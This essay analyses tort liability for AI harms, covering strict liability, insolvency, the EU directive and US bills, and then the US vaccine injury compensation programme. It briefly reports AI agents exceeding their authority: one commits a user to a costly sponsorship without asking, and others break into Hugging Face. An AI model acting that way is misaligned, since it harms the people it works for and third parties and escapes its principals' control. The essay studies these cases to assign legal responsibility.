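So far we have assumed that the developer can pay whatever it owes. Shavell dropped that assumption in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can't lose more than it has, so the part of any harm that exceeds its assets has no effect on its decisions.

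Suppose the developer has $500 million. It can pay for the isolated errors in full, which costs 2 cents a task. The shared fault would cause $2 billion of harm, but the developer could pay only $500 million, so the victims would collect a quarter of what they are owed. A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million has an expected cost of $5 million a year, or 0.5 cents a task, instead of the 2 cents it would be if the developer could pay in full. The developer therefore faces an expected cost of 2.5 cents a task and earns 3 cents, so it continues, even though each task still does a cent more harm than good.

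| Developer's assets | Isolated errors | Shared fault | Total per task | If it earns 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2 cents | 0.5 cents | 2.5 cents | Continues |
| $1 billion | 2 cents | 1 cent | 3 cents | Breaks even |
| $2 billion or more | 2 cents | 2 cents | 4 cents | Stops |

Insolvency also weakens the incentive to take care, and here strict liability can do worse than negligence. Suppose the developer's reasonable precautions include releasing each update in stages. This costs $8 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a shared fault from 2% to 1%, which prevents $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, a developer with $500 million saves $8 million by skipping the stages and adds only $5 million to its expected liability. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if it kept the stages but would be liable for any shared fault if it skipped them, at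 an expected cost of $10 million, so it keeps them.

Shavell finds that, in general, firms take too little care under strict liability once their assets are smaller than the possible harm, but under negligence only once their assets are much smaller. (The gap is narrower in practice, because a careless developer can argue that the fault would have happened anyway.) A legislature that adopts strict liability therefore has reason to keep safety regulation too, or to require insurance so that somebody can pay when the developer can't.

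Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages to smaller awards, even where nobody acted maliciously or recklessly, to make up for the liability nobody could pay after a much larger disaster. In the worked example, the developer with $500 million escapes $15 million a year in expected liability for the shared fault. Adding $150,000 to each of the year's 100 awards of $200,000 would recover that amount and restore the full 4 cents.

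Weil mainly has in mind near misses, small accidents that resemble the feared large one. A missing "not" may be weak evidence of the danger of a bad update. If so, a developer could avoid the extra damages by fixing small errors without making a large accident any less likely. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

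American law already has a kind of strict liability that requires neither carelessness nor a defect. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, summarises it in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. This liability applies to an activity that is not in common usage and that creates a "highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The standard example is blasting with explosives. Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced models the same way.

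Residual harm meets the condition about reasonable care almost exactly, but the other conditions are harder to meet. One dangerous error in 10 million tasks is hardly a highly significant risk to any one person, although a court that looked at the developer's whole operation would see 100 injuries a year. Whether the activity is in common usage also depends on how the court describes it. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but using one is about as ordinary as driving, to which courts in the United States generally apply negligence rules. The florist who lost a grant would get nothing, since the rule covers only physical harm.

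Courts have been reluctant to extend strict liability to more activities. In 1990 a federal appeals court considered a case in which a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago and cost nearly $1 million to clean up. Judge Richard Posner accepted Shavell's point that strict liability can make firms move or reduce a dangerous activity. But he refused to impose it on the chemical's manufacturer, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with careless handling. The 2026 incidents at PocketOS and Hugging Face would be poor test cases for the same reason. In both, the evidence suggested that somebody had missed easy precautions.

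Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University and consultant to the insurer Relm, bases an argument for strict AI liability on a related rule about wild animals. If a tiger escapes and bites someone, its owner is liable whatever precautions the owner took, Lior told Insurance Business. Lior admits this approach to AI is not currently popular, and expects the law to move to negligence eventually, once the industry has found safety measures equivalent to seat belts and airbags.

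Strict liability makes sense while courts don't yet know what reasonable care is. But Shavell's model casts doubt on Lior's prediction that the law will later return to negligence. Some injuries will still occur once every firm has fitted the airbags, and a return to negligence would leave the victims to bear those losses again. That would make sense only if the injuries had become so rare, or so expensive to litigate, that there was little benefit in shifting the losses to firms.

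### Defective and "unavoidably unsafe" products

Since the 1960s, American courts have held sellers strictly liable for defective products. Under section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a seller is liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it took all possible care. Whether this rule helps the hospital patient depends on the kind of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. The patient's lawyer could argue that the missing "not" in the sheet is the same kind of defect. The developer would answer that every copy of the model is identical and ran exactly as built, so any defect must be in the design. In most states the patient would then have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. No such design exists for residual harm, because by definition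 a safer model would have cost more than the injuries it prevented. A design defect claim is therefore close to a negligence claim.

Comment k to section 402A makes an exception for products that, in the present state of knowledge, are "quite incapable of being made safe" for their ordinary use. Its main example is the old rabies vaccine, which often caused serious injuries but was justified because untreated rabies kills. Such a product is not defective if it is properly prepared and comes with proper warnings, and the seller isn't strictly liable merely for supplying something useful with a known and reasonable risk.

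The translation model fits this description rather well, since it is useful, its developer has published the error rate, and nobody can affordably remove the last errors. Courts have applied comment k mostly to medicines and medical devices, and they disagree about whether it protects all prescription drugs or only those that pass a risk-benefit test. If they extended it to AI, American product law would exempt the harms that reformers want strict liability to cover. The exception also relies on warnings, which work only for people who receive them, and the neighbour upstairs had never used the agent and could not have read its terms.

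### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it is due to apply from that date. Products already on the market by then generally stay under the 1985 rules. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It also covers defects that arise later through updates or further learning while the manufacturer still controls the product. A firm that makes a component, such as a model inside someone else's product, can be liable together with the maker of the whole product.

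The victim must still show a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the victim shows they are likely.

The directive keeps the development-risk defence as the common rule, but the relevant state of knowledge now includes what emerges after release, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A country that has already abolished the defence may keep it that way. Finland and Luxembourg had done so for all products under the 1985 rules, and Spain for food and medicines. Other countries may remove it only for particular categories of product, and only if doing so is proportionate and in the public interest. Those categories could in principle include some AI systems.

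The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have prevented it. The care-home resident who ate a vegetable that reacted with her new medicine would probably lose, because no doctor had reported the interaction. The hospital patient has a better chance, because the error rate was already known.

In 2001 the High Court in London decided a similar case under the 1985 rules. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when doctors knew that some blood was infected but had no test to identify which bags. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even if nobody could have avoided the infections, and that the defence did not apply to a known risk. On this reasoning, strict liability would cover the one bad sheet in five million. Later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a product could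 have been safer at a reasonable cost, so the patient could not be sure of winning.

The boiler agent raises a different problem, because the harm came from advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper whose health columnist had recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the revised directive, information is still not a product, but software is. The neighbour would argue that a faulty program produced the advice, and the developer would compare the agent to the columnist. It is uncertain which argument would prevail until a court decides.

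The directive also leaves out whole groups of victims. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and loss of private property or data, so it does not cover the florist's £60,000. A model still in testing has usually not reached the market, which could exclude accidents like the Hugging Face breach. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, noted that members of the European Parliament were concerned that companies' experiments leave people and businesses without full protection.

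### Which firm should pay

Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that strict liability should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions most cheaply. Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this into a test for courts. A court would ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result, so the court would not have to make the comparison itself.

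The developer seems the best party to hold liable for the missing "not", because it sees errors across thousands of deployers and can improve the model for all of them. But if the developer pays for every injury, a hospital may have no financial reason to avoid a risky use. Suppose the model is much worse at Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and makes a dangerous mistake in one sheet out of 5,000. At $200,000 an injury, the expected harm is $40 a sheet, while a human translator costs $20. The hospital knows which patients speak Tigrinya and could send their sheets to a translator, but it saves $20 a sheet by using the model. The developer could charge more for Tigrinya or forbid using the model for it, but only after noticing the problem.

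Putting liability on the deployers also spreads the bill. The shared fault would cost each of the 10,000 deployers $200,000, which a hospital can pay, whereas a $2 billion bill would bankrupt a developer with $500 million. Liable deployers would also put pressure on developers to improve, because a deployer should be willing to pay a cent more per task for a model that causes 3 cents of harm per task than for one that causes 4. But this works only if deployers can tell which model is safer. A hospital with a few thousand sheets can't measure an error rate of one in five million, so the developer would feel little of this pressure.

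If the deployer is liable, a contract that caps the developer's damages can leave the deployer with nearly the whole loss. If the developer is liable, it can raise its prices or require deployers to reimburse it, but no contract between the firms can reduce what it owes the injured third party.

David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, addressed the same problem in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), an article mostly about driverless cars. He would keep ordinary product liability where the cause of a crash is clear and use strict liability where nobody can explain it. The firms that contributed to the car would be jointly liable as a "common enterprise", so the victim would not have to work out whose part had failed. One of his reasons is that it is wasteful to search for a defect that experts cannot find.

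Bertolini's single operator would pay the victim first and then spread the cost through prices, insurance and claims against the other parties. Nuclear law similarly channels liability to the operator of a power station. The victim has one party to claim against, and only that party needs insurance for her claim. Under Vladeck's rule, she has more firms to collect from if one is insolvent, but each of them may buy insurance against the same loss.

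*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a finer division, using the log of an interaction to find where the agent left the task its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. When an agent sets its own goals without checking with the user, Yao would apply strict product liability, drawing on the old rule that an employer isn't liable for what an employee does on a "frolic" of his own. When user and agent plan together, liability would depend on who controlled what.

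This would settle disputes between users and developers more fairly than a single rule, but a person outside the interaction needs a simpler approach. If both firms were liable to her, they could use the log afterwards to divide the bill. By default, the developer should pay for errors that deployers cannot see, while the hospital should pay for the harm caused by sending Tigrinya sheets to a model it knows handles them badly.

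### The American debate in autumn 2026

"Liability" has become popular with both parties in Washington, but people mean very different things by it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that nothing would do more for safety than making AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Taken literally, that is strict liability. But Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, were defending existing law as an alternative to new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Existing law mostly requires carelessness, a defect or intent. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody might be liable.

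Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That is difficult here because no one at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), thought that only the first company could plead ignorance, because after several incidents the rest know what their agents can do.

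Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend that law. Hawley first spoke of "reckless" design, but a fuller account in a Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a lower threshold for developers. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Both tests require fault. It was unclear in early October whether the senators had introduced the bill. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they already had.

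On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability.

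At the September Senate hearing, Paul Ohm called for strict liability for developers and deployers, but LaCasse reports that he would apply it only to deaths and serious physical injuries connected to an AI-related cyber incident. Neither the blocked flue nor the missing "not" involved hacking, so his proposal would not help either victim.

Two earlier federal proposals borrow from product law. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would let private citizens sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. A design claim can rest on a reasonable alternative design, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, but residual harm rules that out. The claim for unreasonably dangerous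 defects looks more promising for a victim, though she would still have to persuade a court that one error in millions is a defect. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, which is the language of negligence.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | What the victim must show besides harm and causation |
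|---|---|---|
| Trump administration's support for existing law | Whoever existing law reaches | Usually carelessness, a defect or intent |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Missing safeguards, or a knowing operator |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Carelessness, a defect, or a broken warranty |
| Blackburn's draft | Developers and deployers | Breach of a duty of care |
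| Ohm's proposal | Developers and deployers | No fault, but only for death or serious injury linked to a cyber incident |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | No fault |

A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Yao explains that California's more modest law, AB 316, stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a standalone defence. A careful hospital doesn't need that defence, because the patient still has to prove a breach.

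Of the federal texts, only Trahan's draft would clearly make a careful developer pay for residual harm, and it is at the earliest stage.

### Proof of causation

Under strict liability, a patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove what caused her injury. Lior regards the missing causal link as one of the two main difficulties with AI, particularly for open models. Logs help, but they can't be used to determine whether a sick patient would have got worse anyway.

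Suppose 1,000 patients a year deteriorate after following a translated sheet, and the model caused 100 of those cases, but nobody can tell which. Each patient has a 10% chance of being one of the 100. The usual rule requires a probability above 50%, so all 1,000 lose their claims and the developer pays nothing for $20 million of harm. If the law presumed causation for all 1,000, the developer would pay $200 million, or 20 cents a task, and might withdraw a model that does more good than harm. If each patient received a tenth of her damages, the developer would pay the correct total of $20 million, but the 100 patients harmed by the model would get only $20,000 each, and the other $18 million would go to 900 patients it didn't harm.

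The problem means that strict liability will reach fewer victims than its supporters tend to suggest, but it is just as bad under negligence, so it isn't a reason to prefer negligence. It also means that presumptions like those in the EU directive need care. The directive requires the victim to show that causation is likely before the court presumes it, which avoids the 20-cent result but doesn't help the patient with a 10% chance.

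### Small developers and open models

A small developer with the same error rate as a large one would cause the same 4 cents of harm per task, so strict liability doesn't obviously treat it unfairly. But a single $200,000 claim might arrive before the small developer has earned anything. Insurance is the normal remedy, if the developer can get it. The EU directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to reclaim damages from a micro or small firm that supplied a software component, so that a start-up can sell to a large company without risking ruin. The victim can still sue either firm.

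The judgment-proof problem raises the opposite concern, that small firms would bear too little liability. The developer with $500 million faces liability of 2.5 cents a task and can undercut a safer rival that faces the full 4 cents. A large company could gain the same advantage by moving its riskiest products into a thinly funded subsidiary. Strict liability without a rule about assets or insurance could therefore push risky work towards the firms least able to pay damages.

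Shavell's analysis fits open models badly. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing per task, so it has no price to raise. It also can't count or recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. If it had to pay for all the harm others did with the model while they kept all the benefit, it would probably stop publishing even models that did far more good than harm. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the product's defects.

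For most residual harm this seems the right division, because the company that downloads the model decides what to use it for and keeps the logs. It works less well where one user could cause a disaster whose damages no user could pay. Only the original developer can prevent such a disaster, by not publishing the model, and an exemption gives it no financial reason to hold back. It is also unclear how far the exemption would cover a large company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services.

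### Slower innovation

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's AI bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. In Shavell's model, some slowing is intended, because the tasks that stop are those that do more harm than good. The worry is that useful work would stop as well. For Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology, writing in *‘Strict liability’*, the attraction is that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes.

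Medical implants offer some evidence. In the 1980s a small American company, Vitek, made jaw implants coated with Teflon, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars on them, and it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that patenting of implants then fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices.

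Like DuPont, an AI developer is a wealthy company that supplies a general-purpose product and earns very little from each use. If hospitals looked too risky, it could refuse to serve them and keep its less dangerous customers. But patients sued DuPont under rules that left its liability uncertain, and much of what it paid went to lawyers. Vladeck expected predictable strict liability to hinder innovation less than an unpredictable search for fault. A developer that knew it would owe about 4 cents a task could add that amount to its price.

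By contrast, Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that American states' limits on damages in malpractice cases were followed by less patenting of medical devices, probably because doctors who face less liability have less use for devices that make treatment safer. This fits the earlier point that strict liability rewards new precautions. Liability seems to affect the kinds of inventions companies make as much as the number.

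Strict liability is harder to reconcile with innovation when many deployments share the same defect, because a developer can't build a $2 billion loss into this year's prices unless someone else agrees to cover the loss when it happens. A cap on liability would make the loss easier to insure, but above the cap it would have the same effect as insolvency, since the developer would ignore the excess harm and victims would not be fully compensated.

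## How vaccine injury compensation works

A no-fault compensation fund pays people who show that a covered cause injured them, without requiring them to prove carelessness. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, and reformers often cite it as a model for AI. Congress created it because vaccine makers faced much the same problem as the developer facing a $2 billion shared fault. Vaccines did far more good than harm, but they severely injured a few people, and the possible cost of lawsuits was too large to build into the price.

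### From swine flu to the 1986 Act

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix died of a new strain of swine flu, and the government decided to vaccinate the whole country. The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover claims for injuries from the vaccine. To get it made, Congress let injured people claim only against the federal government, which could recover its money from a negligent manufacturer. About 45 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine gave roughly one person in 100,000 Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Officials halted the programme in December. More than 4,000 people filed claims. The government agreed in 1978 that people with Guillain-Barré need not prove negligence, and it eventually paid around $90 million.

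The next crisis concerned DTP, a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Its whooping-cough component was whole killed bacteria, which often caused fever and sometimes seizures. Many parents believed that it also caused permanent brain damage, and a 1982 television documentary spread the fear. Americans filed nine lawsuits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual DTP sales. By 1986 it was charging $11.40 a dose, of which $8 was for liability.

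The lawsuits were poor evidence of the vaccine's dangers. In 2006 a team led by the neurologist Samuel Berkovic tested 14 patients whose brain damage doctors had blamed on whooping-cough vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Most of those children would probably have become ill without the vaccine. But a manufacturer in 1985 could not have proved that, and juries were unpredictable.

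President Reagan signed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in November 1986. The act gave injured people an easier route to compensation and protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, which defends the scheme, describes its purpose as compensating the injured, keeping vaccines available and keeping their cost stable.

### A claim from petition to payment

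Suppose a teacher has a flu vaccination and twelve days later can't feel her feet. Her doctors diagnose Guillain-Barré syndrome. The procedure, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) sets out for members of Congress, would go like this:

1. She files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims, with her medical records, within three years of her first symptom. The defendant is the health secretary, and the manufacturer takes no part. Her injury must normally have lasted more than six months.
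2. Medical staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that runs the programme, review the records. The Justice Department then tells the court whether the government contests the claim.
3. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides whether she is entitled to compensation. By law there can be only eight special masters for the whole country.
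4. If she is entitled, the special master sets the amount.
5. She accepts or rejects the judgment. If she accepts, she gets the money but can't sue over the same injury. If she rejects it, she gives up the money and may sue.

The third step is much easier if the teacher's illness is on the Vaccine Injury Table, an official list of the injuries each vaccine may cause and the period in which symptoms must begin. For seasonal flu vaccine, the table includes Guillain-Barré syndrome beginning 3 to 42 days after the injection. Her symptoms began on day 12, so the law presumes that the vaccine caused them unless the government proves another cause.

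If the claimant's symptoms had begun on day 50, she would have to prove causation herself. She would need a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the illness, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. Both sides may need expert witnesses for this, but she would still not have to show that anyone had been careless.

Suppose the illness leaves her with $90,000 of medical costs that no insurer covers and $160,000 of lost earnings, and the special master values her pain at $400,000. She would receive $500,000, because Congress capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. If she had died, the death benefit would have been $250,000, whatever her age or salary. Rizek (2025) confirms in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* that both limits still apply, though there is no cap on the total award. Each limit would now be around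 $750,000 if Congress had let it rise with prices.

The programme also pays a claimant's lawyer, usually even if the claim fails, provided the claim had a reasonable basis and was made in good faith. The lawyer can't take a share of the award, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the lawyer may keep a third.

If the special master hasn't decided within 240 days, a petitioner may withdraw the petition and sue. Few people did so for years, but that changed with Gardasil, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Hundreds of people joined lawsuits against its maker, Merck, and one attorney filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). In one of those cases, the chief special master refused to pay the attorney's fees because it was clear from the petition itself that it was a formality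 before suing Merck.

### The tax on each dose

An excise tax on vaccines pays for the awards. The rate is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25.

When the tax began in 1988, Congress set it at $4.56 a dose for DTP but only 6 cents for a version without the whooping-cough component, because it expected far fewer claims from that version. Doctors and health services choosing between vaccines therefore saw some of the expected cost of injuries in the price, as they should under Shavell's model. Congress replaced these rates with the flat one in 1997, so a vaccine that causes many injuries now carries the same tax as one that causes almost none, if each prevents one disease.

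Overall, though, the flat rate is close to the average cost. Between 2006 and 2024 the fund paid out about $3.7 billion, including lawyers' fees, and manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses. That comes to about 66 cents a dose.

The fund held $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025, according to Rizek. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) reports that the tax raised $131 million in the 2025 fiscal year and interest added $169 million. Awards and legal fees came to $207 million, so the tax alone would no longer have covered them, but the fund's balance would cover more than twenty years of payments at that rate.

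### Whether it is quick and friendly

People had filed about 30,100 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The programme had decided 26,670 of them, almost exactly half in the petitioner's favour. It had paid about $5.6 billion, including some $650 million to lawyers. HRSA says that about one person has received compensation for every million doses, but its figures for 2006 to 2024 show nearly two per million.

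Congress wanted the process to be "as swift and uncomplicated as possible" and ordered special masters to decide within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, concluded that the programme had been slow and sometimes adversarial. The two sides fought over causation instead of fault. She was responding partly to proposals for special medical malpractice courts, whose supporters had expected that removing fault would remove most of the fighting.

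Her study covers the years when the programme was slowest. In 2014 Congress's audit office found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half years excluding the thousands of petitions that blamed vaccines for autism. The special masters heard test cases and found no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism.

The programme has become faster and more generous since then, largely because of the table. In 2017 the health department added Guillain-Barré after flu vaccination and shoulder injuries from the injection itself to it. Petitioners won 77% of the cases decided between 2016 and 2025, according to KFF, compared with 28% in the previous ten years. The earlier figure rises to about 49% without 2011 and 2012, when the programme dismissed most of the autism petitions. Presuming causation seems to speed up compensation more than removing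 the need to prove fault does.

The process is still fairly adversarial. The government conceded only 592 of the 1,452 successful petitions between June 2024 and November 2025 (Pearlman, 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). Most of the others ended in a settlement, in which the government pays without accepting that the vaccine caused the injury.

Legal costs have also risen. In 2016 the programme paid lawyers 10 cents for every dollar it paid petitioners. By 2025 that had reached 45 cents, partly because the average award had fallen from about $334,000 to $138,000 as more people claimed for shoulder injuries. These figures exclude the cost of the government's own lawyers and doctors and of the special masters. The Pearson Commission's figure for tort claims, 85p for each £1 of damages, is still higher, but the saving over tort has shrunk.

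### The separate scheme for emergencies

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines must use a separate programme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for drugs, vaccines and devices used in a declared emergency. Manufacturers again get protection from lawsuits, but claimants get much less in return.

| | Routine vaccines | Emergency countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
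| Who decides | A special master, with appeals to the courts | HRSA's own staff, with no judicial review |
| Time limit | Three years from the first symptom | One year from the vaccination or treatment |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimant's lawyer | The programme usually pays | The claimant pays |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Annual budget from Congress |
| Share of decided claims that succeeded | 50% | 1.5% for COVID-19 |

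By 1 June 2026, people had filed 14,152 COVID-19 claims, about 11,000 of them over vaccines, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Staff had decided 7,407 of the claims, found 109 eligible for compensation and paid 60.

Of the 7,407 claims, staff rejected 2,633 because they were filed after the one-year deadline and 2,944 because they lacked medical records, without judging whether the vaccine had caused the injury. Another 1,457 failed because the evidence was too weak or the injury wasn't covered. About 7% of the claims decided on the evidence succeeded, which is still very low. COVID-19 claimants have no injury table, so they must produce "compelling" medical and scientific evidence, which was hard to find within a year of a new vaccine's release.

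Payments are also usually small. Around three quarters have been for less than $10,000, although one person with a clotting disorder received $5.9 million. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 to someone who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. The teacher with the same illness could get half a million dollars from the ordinary programme.

The scheme was also far too small for a pandemic. By June 2024, staff had decided only a quarter of the claims they had received, according to GAO's *COVID-19*. A fund that works tolerably for a few dozen claims a year can fail when one product reaches most of the population at once.

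### How other countries do it

Germany developed the principle behind many of these schemes. In 1953 its Federal Court of Justice held that people injured by compulsory smallpox vaccination were entitled to compensation. *Comparing No-Fault Compensation Systems for Vaccine Injury* (Fairgrieve, Borghetti and colleagues, 2023) traces the court's reasoning to a Prussian code of 1794, which recognised claims by people who had made a sacrifice for the common good. West Germany passed a national scheme in the early 1960s, and in 1971 it began accepting likely causation instead of requiring strict proof. France followed in 1964. Britain, Japan, New Zealand and the Scandinavian countries created schemes in the 1970s, amid the same fears about the DTP vaccine that later led to the American lawsuits.

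Nineteen vaccine injury compensation schemes existed in 2011 and 25 in 2018. By 2021 there were 43, because many governments wanted to reassure people about COVID-19 vaccines. Fairgrieve and colleagues compare these schemes with leaving injured people to rely on ordinary health and welfare benefits and with letting them sue. They think lawsuits brought during a pandemic would face substantial legal obstacles.

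National schemes differ in how much they pay and in what claimants must give up. The British scheme pays a single fixed sum, which Parliament raised to £120,000 in 2007, and only to people with at least 60% disablement. Recipients can still sue the manufacturer, whereas claimants in the American programme must choose between accepting compensation and suing. A fund can therefore exist without protecting manufacturers from lawsuits, though it then does less to keep manufacturers worried about lawsuits in the market.

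### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* and the shield

Hannah Bruesewitz had a DTP injection in April 1992, when she was five months old. She began having seizures within a day and has had severe disabilities since. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, a month after the health department had removed her condition from the table. The special master rejected it, although the programme paid $126,800 towards their legal costs. They then sued the manufacturer, by then part of Wyeth, arguing that it could have sold a safer vaccine.

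The 1986 Act bars claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the manufacturer prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. Congress took this language from the rule on unavoidably unsafe products. The parents read it as protecting a vaccine only if no safer design was possible, which a court would have to decide case by case. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected this reading by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different design can avoid almost any side effect, so the parents' reading would protect nobody. The Act therefore bars every claim that a covered vaccine's design was defective, but people can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning.

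Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improve their designs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell, but it doesn't generally require the safest design available. Apolinsky and Van Detta (2010), in *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury*, had already criticised the federal schemes for giving manufacturers virtual immunity. They separate risks that remain after all reasonable care from risks that reasonable care could remove or discover. The teacher's illness is residual harm, but the shield would also protect a manufacturer that knew of a safer design and didn't develop it.

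### Did the shield make vaccines less safe?

On paper, manufacturers have a weak incentive to make their vaccines safer. Two manufacturers of the same kind of vaccine pay the same tax per dose, even if one's vaccine injures twice as many people. Making its vaccine safer would not reduce the tax or damages either company pays.

The history of vaccines after 1988 is more reassuring. A gentler whooping-cough vaccine, made from purified parts of the bacterium, replaced the old one for American infants in the second half of the 1990s. Japan had been using such vaccines since 1981, so critics can fairly call the American switch slow. But the liability shield can't explain most of the delay, because the delay began while manufacturers were fully exposed to lawsuits, and publicly funded trials did much to end it.

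RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, shows how safety monitoring can work without lawsuits. The FDA approved it in August 1998. By July 1999, a national reporting system set up under the 1986 Act had collected 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants, and officials told doctors to stop using the vaccine. Its manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in October. The manufacturers of two later vaccines each tested them on more than 60,000 infants before seeking American approval. A manufacturer that may lose its whole market within fourteen months has a strong reason to look for rare side effects, even if it will never pay damages for them.

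The 1986 Act's liability shield doesn't seem to have discouraged new vaccines. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the Act. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose about two and a half times. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines, so this combined estimate doesn't isolate the shield's effect.

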